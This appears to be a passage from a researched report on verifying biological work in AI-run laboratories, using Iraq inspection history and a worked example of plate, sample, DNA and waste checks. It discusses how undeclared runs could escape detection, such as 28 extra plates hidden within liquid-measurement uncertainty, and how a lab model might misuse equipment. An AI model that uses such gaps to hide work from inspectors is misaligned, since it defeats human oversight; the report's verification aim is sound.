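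UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, faced this problem with bacteria that Iraq had bought from foreign suppliers. Iraq said it had used 13 of 103 vials. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) concluded that it would be "virtually impossible" to account for everything grown from opened vials.

GPT-5's experiments were an easier case because a cell extract can't multiply. But LabCritics reports that Ginkgo may extend the approach to microbes and human cells.

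### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. It allows work on dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as developing vaccines, so inspectors would often have to judge the purpose of a laboratory's work as well as check what the laboratory contains.

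From 1995 to 2001, member states of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and plants. An international body would have visited some of these sites and investigated accusations. In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat, and that visits could expose companies' trade secrets and the country's defensive research. Supporters thought that managed access could protect the secrets and that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder. The talks required consensus, so the American refusal ended them.

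In 2022, member states of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) includes compliance and verification among its seven topics. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group made some progress in August 2026, particularly on a mechanism for reviewing new science, but had only five negotiating days left to finish its report for a 2027 conference. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group on December 7 that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance.

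In September 2025, President Trump told the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) treats the speech as a political opening. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could help states collect and compare information, but can't create a verification regime they haven't agreed to. AI also wouldn't give anyone the right to enter a laboratory.

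### The animal-feed plant at Al Hakam

Iraq is the only country where international inspectors have monitored biological weapons work, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. Iraq built its main production plant, Al Hakam, in the desert southwest of Baghdad in 1988, without foreign contractors. After the 1991 Gulf War, it declared the plant a civilian site. Before the first UN biological inspectors arrived, Iraq removed documents, decontaminated buildings and rearranged equipment at all the sites it had used. The inspectors' samples from Al Hakam came back negative.

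Part of the cover story was true. By the time inspectors first came, Al Hakam was making, or at least trying to make, yeast for animal feed, according to UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003).

Inspectors still noticed that the plant had air defenses and bunkers, and that the economic case for its product was weak. A visiting team saw only three chickens. The fermentation tanks held 2,000 to 5,000 liters. Richard Spertzel, the head of UNSCOM's biological team, told The Christian Science Monitor that most makers of this kind of feed "scoff at anything under 100,000".

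The inspectors disagreed about whether Al Hakam was a weapons plant. Some thought it couldn't be, because it lacked the ventilation and containment needed to protect its workers. Iraq later explained that it had accepted a moderate risk of contamination. In a laboratory without workers, missing safety equipment would be even weaker evidence of innocence.

Supply records gave the inspectors stronger evidence. UNSCOM asked UN members for their export records and learned that Iraq had bought about 42 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients microbes grow on. Inspectors could find only 22 tonnes. Iraq said its hospitals had used the other 20 for diagnostic tests.

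The amounts and packaging made it very hard to believe that the medium was for hospitals. *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of UN reports from the Federation of American Scientists, says that hospitals used less than 200 kg a year by Iraq's own figures. At that rate, 20 tonnes would have lasted a century, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. The medium had also arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kg, although hospitals normally get packs of 1 kg or less because it spoils quickly once opened.

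On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents at Al Hakam. In August, after the former head of its weapons programs defected, it also admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with them. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had adjusted the production figures it gave in July to explain the missing growth medium.

The inspectors proved this by tracking the growth media used to feed the microbes. They could not have proved it by counting the microbes themselves. UNSCOM (1999) declined to present a material balance for the biological program because neither side of it had a firm basis.

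In 1990, Iraq made botulinum toxin at a vaccine plant in Al Dawrah, a suburb of Baghdad. Inspectors visited the plant from 1991 to 1995 and concluded that it was legitimate because they saw no changes to its original design. They learned about the toxin only when Iraq admitted making it. If an automated laboratory did undeclared work for a few weeks and then returned to its usual experiments, inspectors would find that work at least as hard to detect.

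Inspectors in Iraq had unusually strong powers. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* says their right to go anywhere at any time is unlikely to be a blueprint for future inspections. By 2002, inspectors also expected export records to be less useful because Iraq had learned to make its own growth medium.

### What an inspector can check

There is no public record of anyone inspecting an AI-run laboratory for undeclared work. The checks below adapt methods from inspections in Iraq and from ordinary laboratory practice.

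| Check | What it could reveal | Is the record independent of the control software? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders against instrument logs | A run that nobody ordered, or an order that someone changed | Only if the customer keeps a copy of the order and the instrument authenticates its own log |
| Consumables against declared runs | Extra runs | Yes for suppliers' invoices and the inspectors' own count, but not for the laboratory's stock list |
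| Retained samples, chosen at random | Undeclared contents in a declared run | Partly, because robots prepare the samples but inspectors can seal and analyze them |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | An order for a dangerous sequence | Yes if an outside company makes the DNA, but not if the laboratory makes its own |
| Waste | Extra runs, or traces of undeclared organisms | Yes for the waste contractor's records and samples that inspectors take themselves |

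Comparing customers' orders with the laboratory's logs is the easiest check, but a mismatch can have a harmless cause. For example, when Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. When an AI system placed the order, inspectors can rely on the customer's copy only if that system can't alter it.

### Counting the plates

GPT-5's project is a good exercise in checking consumables because Smith and colleagues published so many numbers. They report 480 plate designs. Each used one source plate, which held the ingredients, and one reaction plate, so inspectors would expect 960 used plates.

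But the project ran over 580 reaction plates in all. If each of the other 100 also had its own source plate, inspectors would find about 200 plates that the 480 designs didn't explain. The additional plates seem to have been ordinary experiments, since they tested about as many recipes per plate as the rest. The recipe counts for the six rounds also add up to 28,008, while the stated total is 29,527. Neither gap is a sign that anyone hid anything, but inspectors and operators would need to agree in advance on what counts as a run.

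Suppose the operator declares all 580 runs, and inspectors then do the following calculation for reaction plates. The stock figures are invented.

100 in stock at the start + 600 bought − 80 left at the end = 620 used

620 − 580 declared runs − 12 spoiled plates = 28 unexplained

The 28 plates would hold only about 215 milliliters of liquid, less than a cup. But each plate in the project had room for 78 recipes, so 28 plates would be enough to test 2,184 undeclared recipes.

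As with robot parts, inspectors should get the purchase figures from the supplier and count the plates themselves. They should also track a second item, such as the foil that seals each plate, in case the operator reuses plates or buys some secretly.

Liquids are harder to track. Each reaction plate needs 1.92 milliliters of bacterial extract, so 580 plates need about 1.1 liters. If the amount the machines waste is uncertain by 5% of that total, the uncertainty is equivalent to the extract for 29 plates, so the 28 unexplained runs would not stand out.

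Counting plates also doesn't show what was in them, so the flawed plate that contained only two sugars would have looked normal in the count.

### Samples, DNA orders and waste

Inspectors can learn what was in the plates by testing retained samples. All 580 reaction plates would take up roughly 90 liters, so a laboratory could keep every one in a small freezer. Months later, inspectors could choose plates at random to test. If 28 of the 580 had undeclared contents, testing 59 would give a 95% chance of including at least one of the 28.

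Inspectors would need to watch the freezer, or put their own camera on it, because the robots that fill it could swap a plate. If the operator left out an undeclared plate, the plate count should reveal it. UNMOVIC recommends keeping samples in case more sensitive tests become available.

Many companies that make DNA to order check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. They do this before the laboratory receives the DNA, and they keep the records. However, this screening covers only the DNA that laboratories buy. For GPT-5's project, Ginkgo synthesized and assembled the DNA itself, then hired an outside company to produce it in bulk. Inspectors would therefore need to check DNA-making equipment inside the laboratory too. Screening might also miss a harmful sequence that doesn't resemble any known danger.

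The weight of waste is a weak check on the number of runs. If a plate weighs 50 grams, 28 extra runs with two plates each would add less than 3 kg to six months of waste. Biological traces in the waste can be more useful. Samples from Al Hakam's equipment were negative in 1991, but samples taken from its dump sites in 1996, after Iraq had told inspectors where to look, contained anthrax spores. Laboratories often sterilize their waste, so inspectors should sample it before that step.

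### Safety proposals for autonomous laboratories

Most published safety proposals are meant to prevent accidents, but some would also help inspectors. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes safety boundaries for AI-driven laboratories. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) builds on it with a system called VERID, which simulates the experiment before the robots start and checks limits such as how much a container can hold and which chemicals are unsafe to mix. After the run, VERID reconstructs it for a human reviewer, matching the code with video of the robot and a history of each well. Inspectors could use these reconstructions if the video came from a camera that the laboratory's software couldn't alter.

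*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) would require a manifest, an index of the event log and the data-processing scripts for every run used to produce a reported number. In the planned public release, digital fingerprints or simulated data would replace some of the commercially restricted files. Inspectors could later check an original file against its fingerprint, but simulated data would not show what the laboratory did. The proposal still requires institutional approval and on-site training in addition to software checks.

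For cloud laboratories, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) reports proposals to screen customers and create a security consortium like the one for gene synthesis companies. Each laboratory sees only the orders it receives, but a consortium might notice a customer whom several laboratories had turned away, if competitors were willing to share customers' names.

These ideas have had little testing. *Safe-SDL* cites a benchmark that tests language models on laboratory safety risks, but a model that recognizes a risk could still misuse the equipment. In the GPT-5 project, an automatic check let through only two flawed designs out of 480, but it screened for unworkable experiments, and nothing suggests that GPT-5 was trying to deceive it.

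No one has publicly reported a test of whether inspectors can find undeclared runs deliberately hidden in an automated laboratory. Such a test would be fairly cheap. A laboratory could mix a few dozen harmless undeclared plates with several hundred declared ones, give inspectors access to the invoices, logs and freezer, and record which checks revealed the undeclared plates.
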